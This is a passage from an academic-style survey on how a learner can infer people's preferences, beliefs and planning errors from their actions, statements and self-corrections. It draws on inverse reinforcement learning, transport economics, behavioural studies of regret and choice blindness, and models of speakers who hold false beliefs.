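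Both studies rule out three of the four cells in Ruth's table from the start. CLIPS is uncertain about the rationality parameter β, but its prior allows only positive values, so it can't treat the person as anti-rational. It also assumes that her instructions describe steps from her real plan. The researchers wrote the instructions to suit the goals, so the experiments don't show what happens when words and actions conflict. Ying and colleagues add that their model does not allow for systematic biases. They also report that it sometimes misjudged the goal when the person stood idle for a few extra steps, and it would probably misread Joan too.

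Words can also help a learner interpret actions without reporting anyone's wants. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...*, gave a system written rules along with pictures of what a player did. Some mazes looked identical but had different rules. A red key opened a red door in one and a door of another colour in the other, so the same step towards the key was evidence for different goals. A language model turned the rules into a formal model of the maze, and a separate program inferred the player's goal from her moves. The system's answers matched human judgements better than those of larger models asked to reason directly, including OpenAI's o3. The learner must trust that whoever wrote the rules knows how the maze works.

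### Comments on corrections

Robots that learn from physical corrections face a similar ambiguity, because one movement changes several things at once. A driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from traffic cones may also move it away from a puddle. A learner given only the steering raises its estimate of how much she cares about both. If she adds "Stay away from the cones!", *QuickLAP* raises its estimate for the cones and leaves its estimates for unmentioned features almost unchanged. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from corrections alone.

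This system treats a comment as more reliable the more precisely it specifies each change, as scored by a language model. A vague "Stay away!" gets a low score, so the physical correction counts for more. As the score approaches its maximum, the assumed error in the words shrinks to zero and they override the correction. This makes sense if vagueness is the only problem with speech, but a driver can also be precise and wrong. If she says "cones" when she means "barriers", the system would give her mistaken words more weight than her physical correction.

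*Masked IRL* (2025) applies the same idea to demonstrations that a person gives a robot arm. Someone who says "Stay away from my laptop" tells the learner which parts of the scene she cares about, so it can ignore accidental patterns in the rest. Her demonstrations in turn clarify instructions that are too vague on their own. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

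### Stated and observed choices

Economists have combined words and actions for much longer to predict how people will travel. They call real choices revealed preferences and answers to hypothetical questions stated preferences. Some preferences are hard to infer from real journeys, because slow routes are often cheap and fast ones expensive, and because nobody can choose a service that doesn't exist. A survey can vary cost and time separately and include proposed services, but people may not do what they say they would. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990), in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, combined the two kinds of data for commuters and concluded that stated intentions help to predict behaviour if the analyst corrects for the biases and errors in them.

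The method gives each source its own scale. Let xᵢ list the features of option i, such as its cost and travel time, and let r list how much the traveller cares about each feature. Leaving out terms specific to one source, the model is

Observed choice: P(i) ∝ exp(β_a r · xᵢ)

Stated choice: P(i) ∝ exp(β_s r · xᵢ)

The scale is µ = β_s/β_a. The analyst estimates r and µ together by maximising the product of the likelihoods of the two sets of choices. A µ below 1 means answers are noisier than real choices, and a µ above 1 means they are more consistent.

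Observed choices alone determine only the product β_a r, and stated choices only β_s r. Comparing the two gives µ, but not β_a or β_s separately, so µ doesn't measure how rational travellers are. The sign of µ shows whether words and actions point the same way, but not whether either points towards what people want, because reversing the signs of r, β_a and β_s together changes no probability. Ruth's table has the same ambiguity, and economists choose its top-left cell by assuming that β_a is positive.

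*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, combined 255 real choices between train, bus and car with 434 stated ones. The estimate of µ, which compares the noise in the two sources, was 1.33. This was not significantly different from 1, so there was no clear difference in noise. But the sources implied different values of time. Business travellers' real choices implied that saving an hour on the main part of the journey was worth about 1,500 yen to them, while their stated choices implied about 400 yen. The combined model gave about 560 yen.

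µ cannot explain this gap, because the value of time is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, and µ cancels out of that ratio. The gap may be due to chance, since none of the three estimates of the weight on business travellers' time was statistically distinguishable from zero. People could also make different trade-offs in surveys than in real choices, in which case the combined figure averages two different trade-offs.

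The general appeal of trains and buses, apart from features such as cost and time, also differed between survey answers and real choices. Morikawa and colleagues estimated it separately for each source and used the figures from real choices in their forecasts. They relied on the survey to estimate the appeal of more trains with better carriages, which the real choices could not show. They predicted that running 13 such trains a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year to 5.36 million.

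Agreement between speech and action is weaker evidence of people's preferences than it seems. Analysts often test whether one set of relative preferences fits both sources about as well as a separate set for each. *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) showed with simulated data that this test can miss errors when both sources are wrong in the same direction. Suppose expensive cars are also more stylish, and the analyst has no data on style. Buyers then seem to care less about price than they do, so the analyst overestimates what they would pay for a feature such as longer range. If people also exaggerate in surveys what they would pay for range, the two errors match and the test doesn't detect them.

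When what people say conflicts with what they do, economists handle the conflict according to what they want to predict. Buckell and Hess (2019), in *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, combine a survey of American smokers and recent quitters with data on real purchases. They take the relative importance of features such as price from the survey and the overall scale from the purchases, because people may react too strongly to the few features that a survey lists. They also correct the general appeal of each product in repeated steps until the predicted market shares match the real ones. For example, if the survey implies that cigarettes have 40% of the market and their real share is 80%, the first step adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the value of cigarettes.

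This is a sensible way to forecast sales, because the goal is to predict real purchases. But it treats any gap between what smokers say and do as survey error. If many smokers are like Joan, the correction counts the pull of nearby cigarettes as a higher value for smoking, and an assistant that used the corrected values as her reward function would keep supplying her with cigarettes. The model that represents this pull separately can fit the same purchases while treating the gap as a flaw in her planning.

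## What people say about their own mistakes

If an analyst mistakes the pull of nearby cigarettes for a taste for smoking, Joan can correct him by saying, "I shouldn't have smoked last night." Unlike "I want to quit," which describes only her reward function, this is also evidence about her planner, because she is reporting that she did something that went against what she wants.

The smoking example shows how much this adds. Suppose the learner has never watched Joan and gives each of the four explanations of her a 25% probability. It knows there were cigarettes on the table last night, and it again assumes that what she says about her wants is true 90% of the time.

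| Explanation of Joan | After "I want to quit" | After "I shouldn't have smoked last night" |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit, strong pull | 45% | 73% |
| Wants to quit, no pull | 45% | 10% |
| Wants to smoke, no pull | 5% | 8% |
| Wants to smoke, strong pull | 5% | 9% |

The first sentence leaves the learner's probability that the pull is strong at 50%, and the second raises it to 82%, because a person who wants to quit and feels no pull would rarely have a cigarette to regret. The second sentence is slightly weaker evidence that she wants to quit (83%, compared with 90% for the first), because people who like smoking have more cigarettes to talk about, and some of them will express regret insincerely. This works even if Joan doesn't know why she smoked, since she only has to compare what she did with what she wants.

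### Bad luck and bad decisions

As with the stale cake, regret is evidence about the planner only if it concerns the decision. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers Ruth's utility by 1 and getting soaked lowers it by 5. If the chance of rain is 10%, going without the umbrella lowers her utility by 0.5 on average, so she is right to leave it at home. If the chance is 60%, going without lowers it by 3, so she should take the umbrella.

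Ruth leaves her umbrella at home on a day with a 10% chance of rain, gets soaked, and says, "I wish I'd taken my umbrella." The learner can infer that she minds being soaked more than carrying an umbrella, but nothing about how well she plans. A learner that takes her remark as an admission of bad planning will tell her to carry the umbrella on every such day, which leaves her 0.5 a day worse off than her own habit does. If she leaves it at home on a day with a 60% chance of rain and stays dry, she has made a poor decision but will probably never mention it.

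Regret about an outcome compares what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Regret about a decision compares the expected rewards of two actions, given what the person believed when she chose, and the learner has to know or infer those beliefs to use it. People often mix up the two. Baron and Hershey found in 1988 that people judged the same medical decision more harshly when the patient did badly.

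### Letting people correct their own choices

An experimenter can keep luck from influencing what people call a mistake by asking them to reconsider a choice before they learn how it turned out. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known example of someone correcting a choice this way. His theory of rational choice includes the sure-thing principle, under which a person choosing between two options should ignore anything that would be the same under both. The economist Maurice Allais tested him with two pairs of lotteries. Each pair has a safer lottery and a riskier one, and most tickets pay the same prize in both. The pairs differ only in the size of that shared prize, so a person who follows the principle takes the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. Many people instead take the safer lottery when the shared prize makes its payout certain, and the riskier one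 otherwise. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage did this too, and then convinced himself that he had made an error.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would see such choices as errors. Their 110 participants, mostly students, first looked at six axioms, which are rules that a consistent chooser should follow. Under one axiom, someone who picks lemon cake from lemon, chocolate and carrot should also pick lemon when the carrot cake is gone. The participants saw the rules as diagrams of coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to have the experimenters apply it for them or to make the choice themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. The experimenters also mixed in six rules that prescribed the opposite of each axiom, to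 identify people who would agree to anything.

Participants chose the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that had led people to break the axioms in earlier studies. People who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30% of the time, and people who had not endorsed it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A learner therefore couldn't have inferred from these lottery choices which rules people wanted to follow.

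Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck later repeated this online with 500 people and a single axiom, independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle.

| Rule that people endorsed and then broke | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
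|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom kept the axiom nearly four times out of five. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this to mean that the original choice was usually the mistake, since people had more information when they revised it. They add that their evidence doesn't settle whether violating an axiom is a mistake in general.

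The online results are much weaker. People revised their choices to fit independence no more often than to fit its opposite, so these revisions are poor evidence that people cared about the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to noisier decisions online. But among people who scored below average on a test of resisting quick wrong answers, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it, while above-average scorers were about as likely to drop it (30%) as to change their choices (27%). If the revisions came from clearer thinking, we would expect the above-average scorers to favor changing their choices more than the below-average scorers did.

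The 37% who left the conflict unresolved are hard for a learner to interpret, because they say they want a rule to govern their choices but stand by choices that break it. Some were probably tired, since in a version with more conflicts to resolve, people left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones. If a learner asks for many corrections, the later ones will probably be worse.

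In an interview published by Caltech, Nielsen says that it would sound crazy to tell someone who buys apples that she really prefers oranges. Nielsen's method avoids this by letting the person decide which choice was wrong.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 students make imaginary retirement investments and described the same gambles in different ways. For example, 25% of the students chose one of two options when it was described as a two-stage gamble, and 43% chose it when they saw the overall odds. When a student's answers to two versions differed, the survey showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. If the student said no, it asked which answer better represented their preference. About half the time, the survey instead showed two answers that already agreed, to check whether the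 prompt alone made people change their answers.

Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, prompting led to a revision in 46% of inconsistent cases and 1.9% of consistent ones. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%. Cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A fell from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%, although over half of the students had said they could imagine having such preferences.

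Students did not become more likely to follow one axiom, which is that a choice shouldn't depend on whether you reached it by turning down a sure payoff. They broke it 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end, so the payoff they gave up may really matter to some of them.

When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students why they had revised a choice, 45.7% of the answers were that they had made a mistake at first, and 38.4% were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both as support for the axioms, because they think the process helped the students understand their preferences. A learner should distinguish the two answers. The first means that the reward function stayed the same and the planner erred. The second, taken literally, means that the reward function changed and the planner may have worked well throughout, in which case the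 earlier choices were right when the student made them.

The students' choices in the two sessions agreed slightly more after reconsideration than before (72.2% against 68.1%), which suggests that the students were moving towards stable choices, though not very far.

The direction of the revisions can also be read in two ways. The students moved on average towards riskier investments, which looks like a change in taste. But Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model in which each student has a fixed attitude to risk at any one time and answers with random error. In that model, average attitudes to risk did not clearly change, and the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. On this reading, most students would have preferred the riskier options from the beginning, and their cautious answers were often mistakes. Both readings fit the revisions, but the second follows only if the model's assumptions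 about risk are right.

### Arguments that change what people call a mistake

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people Allais's lotteries, showed each person an argument against the choices they had made, and let them choose again. The most common response was still to violate Savage's sure-thing principle. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling, because participants rated the argument against the principle as more compelling, even in the problem where most followed it.

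Those choices were imaginary and the first group was small, but *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* reports a similar result from 147 people who chose for real money. At first, 60 of them violated the principle. After reading an argument for following it, 32 of those 60 did. The other 87 read Allais's argument for violating it, and 31 of them switched to the pattern he defended. The total number of violations went from 60 to 61.

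The gap between this and the laboratory results of Nielsen and Rehbeck is smaller than it looks, because their 47% is an average over six axioms. On the two simplest, people changed their choices in almost 80% of conflicts, but on independence they did so in only 34%. People readily agree that they should make the same choice when given the same two options, but they are much less sure about independence, the principle that Savage and Allais disagreed about.

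Armstrong and Mindermann had pointed out that judgements of what is irrational vary within one person as well as between cultures. The experiment with 147 people deliberately produced this variation, and many participants changed sides after reading one short argument. What a person has recently read or heard, and how someone asks her the question, can therefore determine which of her choices she calls a mistake.

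A machine that asks people for corrections can also persuade them that their choices were mistakes. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper uses planner–reward pairs to define when a machine manipulates or overrides someone's preferences: it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. The definition doesn't help if the machine infers that reward function from her corrections. If its questions persuade her to regret eating cake, it will infer that she never wanted cake, and the definition won't count its influence as manipulating or overriding her preferences.

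### What people don't know about themselves

Sincere people may not notice their own mistakes, even when no one is arguing with them. In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) studied people's tendency to see biases in others more easily than in themselves. They described 14 biases in neutral words and asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they and the average American showed each one. The difference measured the blind spot. According to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015), only one of 661 people said they were more biased than average.

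Scopelliti and colleagues explain this blind spot by the evidence people use. Someone judging a handsome man's speech doesn't remember his looks affecting her, so she concludes that they didn't. She can't see other people's thoughts, so she judges their bias by what they do. The size of the blind spot was unrelated to intelligence or decision-making skill, so people who think they are unusually unbiased are not usually right. People with larger blind spots also took less notice of advice and gained less from training against bias.

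A learner should therefore give much less weight to "I'm not swayed by that sort of thing" than to "I shouldn't have bought that", because the first is a general claim about how the person makes choices and the second is about one choice they can look back on. The learner might also ask Ruth what she wants and ask her colleagues how she tends to go wrong, since each is better placed than the other to answer. But the colleagues would need to know what she wants before they could tell her mistakes from her preferences, and they have blind spots too.

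Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little access to the causes of their behaviour. They described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by guessing what would plausibly cause them, much as an onlooker would.

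Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't report accurately on how they reach judgements, but they accepted that people generally know what they currently feel, what they think of things and what they plan to do. If that is right, people's reports about their rewards (what they value) are more reliable than reports about their planners (how they choose actions). Others thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far even about planners. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that it is unfair to expect a person to report an effect that appears only when many people are compared. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, but do worse when asked for reasons later.

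In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people may not notice when they are explaining a choice they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face had. In 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues reported the same effect, which they call choice blindness, with jam and tea in a supermarket.

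People may have been close to indifferent between the faces, in which case accepting the wrong one mattered little to them. Whether people notice the swap also depends on how they are questioned. When Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, they guided some people through carefully recalling the moment they chose, and those people detected the swap 80% of the time. But the false explanations can have lasting effects. In a later study by Johansson's group, people given the wrong photograph tended to prefer that face when they chose again.

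So to learn from Ruth's judgment of an old choice, a learner has to show her an accurate record of it. If the record wrongly lists carrot cake instead of lemon, she may defend ordering carrot cake and order it later. The learner also has reason to give more weight to her verdict on a choice than to her explanation of it.

### What counts as a bias

Calling two choices inconsistent requires deciding that the situations were the same in every way that matters. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong gives the example of someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch. Nobody calls this irrational, because the time of day is a good reason to want different food. Armstrong sees rationality as mostly logic plus a theory of which differences don't matter.

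Armstrong illustrates this with anchoring, the bias shown when digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for chocolate and wine. He imagines three versions of such an experiment. In the first, the buyer hears a random number in a quiet classroom. In the second, the seller insults or compliments her before she makes an offer. In the third, the seller does the same, and the buyer knows the exchange will be broadcast. In each version, something unrelated to the item changes what she will pay. Armstrong calls her response a bias in the first version and perfectly rational in the third, and puts the second in between.

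The buyer's offers alone don't justify these labels. Armstrong thinks they come from the stories people tell about themselves, in which a few complex emotions such as pride or shame explain most of what they do, and small isolated preferences are quirks they could lose without changing who they are. A public insult affects the buyer's pride, while a random number is unrelated to any such emotion. A commenter made the same point about people who trade in circles and lose money each time, the standard proof of irrationality. Someone who enjoyed the trading would be paying for entertainment, so calling it a mistake assumes that people don't care about that sort of enjoyment.

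Benjamin and colleagues let students decide which differences between situations mattered. When students kept inconsistent answers, the reason they gave most often (56.8%) was that the two situations were different enough to justify them. The experimenters had designed the situations to be the same, so a learner that assumed the experimenters' theory would have recorded these answers as errors.

Armstrong suggests that people first teach a machine to recognise the main emotions and stories they care about, and only then let it interpret what people say about their values. He admits that the teaching also consists of human answers, but he expects it to work better than letting a machine invent its own categories. He also admits that the stories are inconsistent, so people would still have to choose how to resolve the inconsistencies.

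### Preferences about one's own preferences

When Joan calls smoking a mistake, she is also telling the learner that she wants it to model her smoking as a lapse. In the talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner lists three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit. She might take a pill that would stop her smoking if offered one, have certain feelings and ways of talking about smoking, or try to change a powerful AI's code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. Joan could easily do one of these and not the others, for instance by talking about quitting for years but refusing the pill, so the learner can't tell from her words alone which of the three to expect.

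Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, compares people's wishes about how they are modelled with the reasoning behind conversation. For example, a driver flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers. He expects her to work out that he has a reason for flashing, and that the reason involves what he expects her to conclude. Each has a model of the other that contains a simpler model of themselves.

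A similar problem arises when a machine tries to learn a person's values. Steiner says that values exist only as part of some model of the person, so the machine must choose a model, and the obvious choice is the one the person thinks best. But to find that out, the machine needs a model of the person's preferences about models, which it must also choose. Steiner sees two ways to stop. One is to look for a model which implies that the person would choose that same model, like the fixed points in Wentworth's account of communication. The other is to stop after a few steps, as people do in conversation, where the innermost model can be crude without doing much harm.

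Steiner thinks the comparison fails in an important way. In conversation, the driver holds all the nested models in his own head, and each is simpler than the one that contains it. A person judging a model of herself would have to be larger than the model, and whatever judged her judgements would have to be larger still, so each step is harder than the last. People are also inconsistent, and nobody can hold a complete model of herself in mind. He worries that anything able to approve such models in full would no longer be much like a human.

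A correction like Joan's avoids some of this, because she judges one evening and doesn't need a model of her whole self. But a person can disagree with her own corrections. Suppose that every night Ruth regrets eating the canteen cake, but she also says she wishes she could eat cake without feeling guilty, as her sister does. A learner that considers only her regret will keep cake out of the canteen, while one that also considers her wish will leave it there.

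## Speakers whose beliefs about the world are false

Ruth can know exactly what she wants and still ask for the wrong thing because she is mistaken about the world. Most of the speaker models so far ignore this possibility, so a learner that uses them treats each request as direct evidence of what she wants.

### "Open door 1"

A lemon cake is behind one closed door and a chocolate cake is behind another. Ruth tells her assistant, "Open door 1." She may want lemon and think the lemon cake is there, or want chocolate and think the chocolate cake is there. She is sincere, helpful and sensible in both cases, so assuming a positive β, which rules out the reversed pair, doesn't determine which cake she wants.

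To represent the two cases, the speaker model needs a belief term. Let b(s) be the probability that Ruth gives to each possible state s of the world. Her choice of words now depends on her reward function and her beliefs together:

P(u | R, b) ∝ exp(β × Σₛ b(s) × R(what the listener's response to u brings about in s))

With two doors this becomes simple. Let r be Ruth's reward for lemon minus her reward for chocolate, and let q be the probability she gives to the lemon cake being behind door 1. Opening door 1 instead of door 2 gains her r if she is right about the lemon and loses her r if she is wrong, so she expects to gain qr − (1 − q)r, which is (2q − 1)r. If those are the only two things she could say,

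P("Open door 1") = σ(β(2q − 1)r)

The instruction is therefore evidence only about the product (2q − 1)r. A product of 1.6 could come from r = 2 and q = 0.9, from r = −2 and q = 0.1, or from r = 4 and q = 0.7, a stronger wish with a weaker belief. Repeating the instruction doesn't help distinguish these cases, since every repetition depends on the same product.

Suppose the assistant has seen that the chocolate cake is behind door 1. It thinks Ruth is equally likely to want either cake, and 80% likely to be right about which is where. It also expects her to name the door that fits her wants and beliefs 90% of the time. After she says "Open door 1", it can ask one question, which it expects her to answer truthfully 90% of the time. The last two columns show what it should think if she answers "Lemon" when asked which cake she would like, or when asked what she thinks is behind door 1.

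| Explanation of Ruth | Before she speaks | After "Open door 1" | She would like "Lemon" | She thinks door 1 hides "Lemon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants chocolate, right about the doors | 40% | 72% | 23% | 28% |
| Wants lemon, wrong about the doors | 10% | 18% | 53% | 62% |
| Wants lemon, right about the doors | 40% | 8% | 23% | 3% |
| Wants chocolate, wrong about the doors | 10% | 2% | 1% | 7% |

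The instruction alone makes the assistant 74% sure that she wants chocolate. If she then says she would like lemon, it becomes 76% sure of lemon. Her answer about the door would instead make it 65% sure of lemon, although that answer doesn't mention what she wants. Such an answer is useful to a learner that trusts people more about where they think things are than about what they want.

An assistant that assumed Ruth was always right about the doors would start out 90% sure that she wanted chocolate, and hearing that she would like lemon would only lower that to 50%. An assistant that thought she was as likely to be wrong as right would learn nothing from the instruction about what she wanted.

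### What separates a want from a belief

When Ruth says "I'd like the lemon cake", she states a goal, and the probability that she says it depends on her reward function, regardless of where she thinks the cake is. The probability that she says "Open door 1" also depends on her beliefs, because opening the door is a means to what she wants. If she gives a reason, as in "Open door 1, I'd love some lemon cake", the learner finds out both what she wants and where she thinks it is.

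How she expresses the belief may matter too. If she says "Bring me the lemon cake behind door 1", she takes the cake's location for granted, whereas if she says "I think the lemon cake is behind door 1", she states it as a claim the listener could dispute. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites Sahoo's finding that language models take fewer unjustified actions when users state an assumption openly. Two of the three models also took fewer justified actions, so the wording seems to have made them more hesitant in general.

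The assistant may also know what Ruth has seen. If she watched the baker put the cakes away, q is close to 0 or 1 and the assistant can infer the sign of r from the instruction.

An assistant can also learn what a speaker wants by correcting her false belief and seeing whether she changes her request. Suppose she asks it to open another door, and it tells her that the lemon cake is behind door 2. If she believes it and says "Open door 2, then," the assistant learns as much as if she had said which cake she would like. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses a similar case to test language models. A speaker asks "Can you open the window?" without knowing that the handle is broken, and a listener who knows should tell her.

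The new information has to determine what she believes, though. Suppose the assistant only swaps the two cakes while Ruth watches, without letting her see which is which. She will now ask for door 2 whichever cake she wants, because she thinks that cake is now there, so the assistant learns nothing.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a learner that starts with tasks where it already knows the person's reward and infers what she believes about how her actions affect the world. It then uses those beliefs to infer what she wants in new tasks. This suits a lasting misconception, such as a wrong idea of how a vehicle responds to its controls, but it wouldn't help with the doors if Ruth's mistake about them was a one-off.

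### What the speaker has seen

A speaker's limited knowledge also changes what a listener can infer from the things she doesn't say. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, worked this out with a rational speech act speaker who has only partial knowledge. She has made some observation o. The listener knows how much she looked at, written a, but not what she found:

P(u | w, a) = Σₒ P(u | o, a) × P(o | a, w)

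In one of their scenarios, Laura receives three letters and says that some of them have checks inside. Suppose it is common knowledge that the number of letters with checks is equally likely to be one, two or three, and that she can say only "some" or "all". If she has opened all three, the calculation is the same as for Ruth's cookies at β = 1, and the probability that all three contain checks falls to 1/9. If she has opened only two, she can't be sure that "all" is true, so she says "some" whatever she found. Her saying "some" is then no evidence about how many letters contain checks, so the probability stays at 1/3.

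Goodman and Stuhlmüller had 50 people divide 100 dollars of bets among the possible numbers of checks. People bet much less on three than on two when Laura had opened every letter, but not when she had opened only one or two. In a second experiment, Laura had opened two letters and said that one had a check inside. People thought three checks unlikely but did not clearly favour one over two, since the unopened letter might hold another. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets across both experiments.

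These results exclude answers from people who didn't accept the set-up. Even when Laura said she had opened only one letter, people bet 27 dollars on average that she knew the exact number. A learner that believes what a speaker says about how much she has seen may therefore be less sceptical than a human listener. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, found that the speaker's knowledge affects the inference while people are still reading.

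*Modeling pragmatic inference* extends the model to a listener who doesn't know how much the speaker has seen and must infer that too. If the listener thinks it equally likely that Laura opened two letters or all three, hearing "some" makes him 57% sure that she opened only two. He then gives a 24% probability to all three letters containing checks, which is between the two earlier answers.

The same correction applies when the learner infers what a speaker wants. If Ruth could see only the eight cakes in the front row when she said "I like the lemon one", the learner should conclude that she prefers it to the other seven, not that it is her favorite of all nineteen.

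### Beliefs and wants from movement

People can also infer wants and beliefs separately from actions alone. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks may park. From his office he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find that truck in the far spot.

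The first half of his walk is ambiguous in the same way as "Open door 1", because he could be hoping for Lebanese or Mexican food. The second half resolves the ambiguity because the observers know what he has just seen. He turns down the Lebanese truck when it is in front of him, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican one.

The model by Baker and colleagues does this calculation with Bayes' rule. In the notation used here, for a single step,

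P(b₀, b₁, R, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) × P(b₁ | o, b₀) × P(o | s) × P(b₀, R, s)

The student starts with beliefs b₀, makes observation o in state s, updates his beliefs to b₁, and takes the action a that suits b₁ and his reward function R. Baker and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones on 73 animations. The table shows each model's correlation with people's ratings.

| Model | Ratings of what he wants | Ratings of what he believed |
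|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| He always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Cues from his motion only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model that assumes true beliefs can't represent a mistaken student, so it was bound to do badly at inferring beliefs. It also did worse at inferring what the student wanted, which matters more for a learner of preferences. The motion cues predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model, though with weights fitted to those ratings, so the main evidence for the full model is its performance on wants. All these figures measure agreement with human observers, since an animated student has no real tastes to check against.

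*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also models temptation. Its learner infers a person's rewards, her beliefs and how heavily she discounts later rewards, all from where she walks. In one animation, she takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the short route. If a noodle shop on the long route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. The learner infers her preferences and beliefs together, because what her route shows about one depends on the other. If she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, her route is most probable when she likes noodles a lot, but if she didn't believe it was open, the route is no evidence about noodles.

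When 71 people wrote their own explanations of this route or a similar one, they appealed more to false beliefs and ordinary preferences than to temptation. Another group, who were told that the walker had accurate knowledge and had already seen two trips suggesting she liked the café, rated temptation explanations highest. The earlier trips may account for part of this difference, but the observers' assumptions about her knowledge probably mattered too. An assistant has to choose between the same explanations for Joan's smoking. If she smokes because she thinks her brand is harmless, correcting that belief would help her more than removing her cigarettes.

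### Statements of belief and mistaken requests

People often describe beliefs in words, and a learner can include these statements in its speaker model if it knows how much confidence each phrase implies. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) built a system that translates sentences about beliefs into claims about probability. The fitted minimum probabilities are 75% for "believes", 20% for "might" and 95% for "must". The system then checks each claim against the beliefs it infers from how a player searches for keys in a maze. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with ratings by 186 people, while those of a version that assumed the player knew where the keys were correlated at 0.10.

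By these thresholds, if Ruth says she believes the lemon cake is behind door 1, q is at least 0.75. Then 2q − 1 is positive, so "Open door 1" suggests that she wants lemon. If she says only that the cake might be there, q could be as low as 0.2. Taken literally, her remark means 2q − 1 could be positive or negative, so the assistant can't tell which cake she wants. The thresholds come from ratings of sentences about somebody else, so they are only a rough guide to what people mean when they describe their own beliefs.

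Software agents that carry out tasks for people meet the door problem constantly. A programmer sees an error saying that a package is missing and asks for a reinstallation, when the package is already there and the program is running in the wrong environment. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, write the inference as

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g)

where g is the request, o is what the user saw and τ is the conversation so far. They offer this as a description of the problem and don't compute it. In a sample of real coding conversations, they judged about 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed and adapted in 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes instructions that merely left something out, so it overstates how often users were wrong.

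Ruan and colleagues tested six language models on 390 constructed cases in which the user's request rested on a mistake. Prompting a model to work out the user's beliefs and background before proposing a solution usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score rose from 24 to 37 out of 100. Also giving it ten turns of conversation raised the score to 68, so evidence about the user helped more than the instruction did. Another language model scored the solutions, though its scores agreed well with those of human raters.

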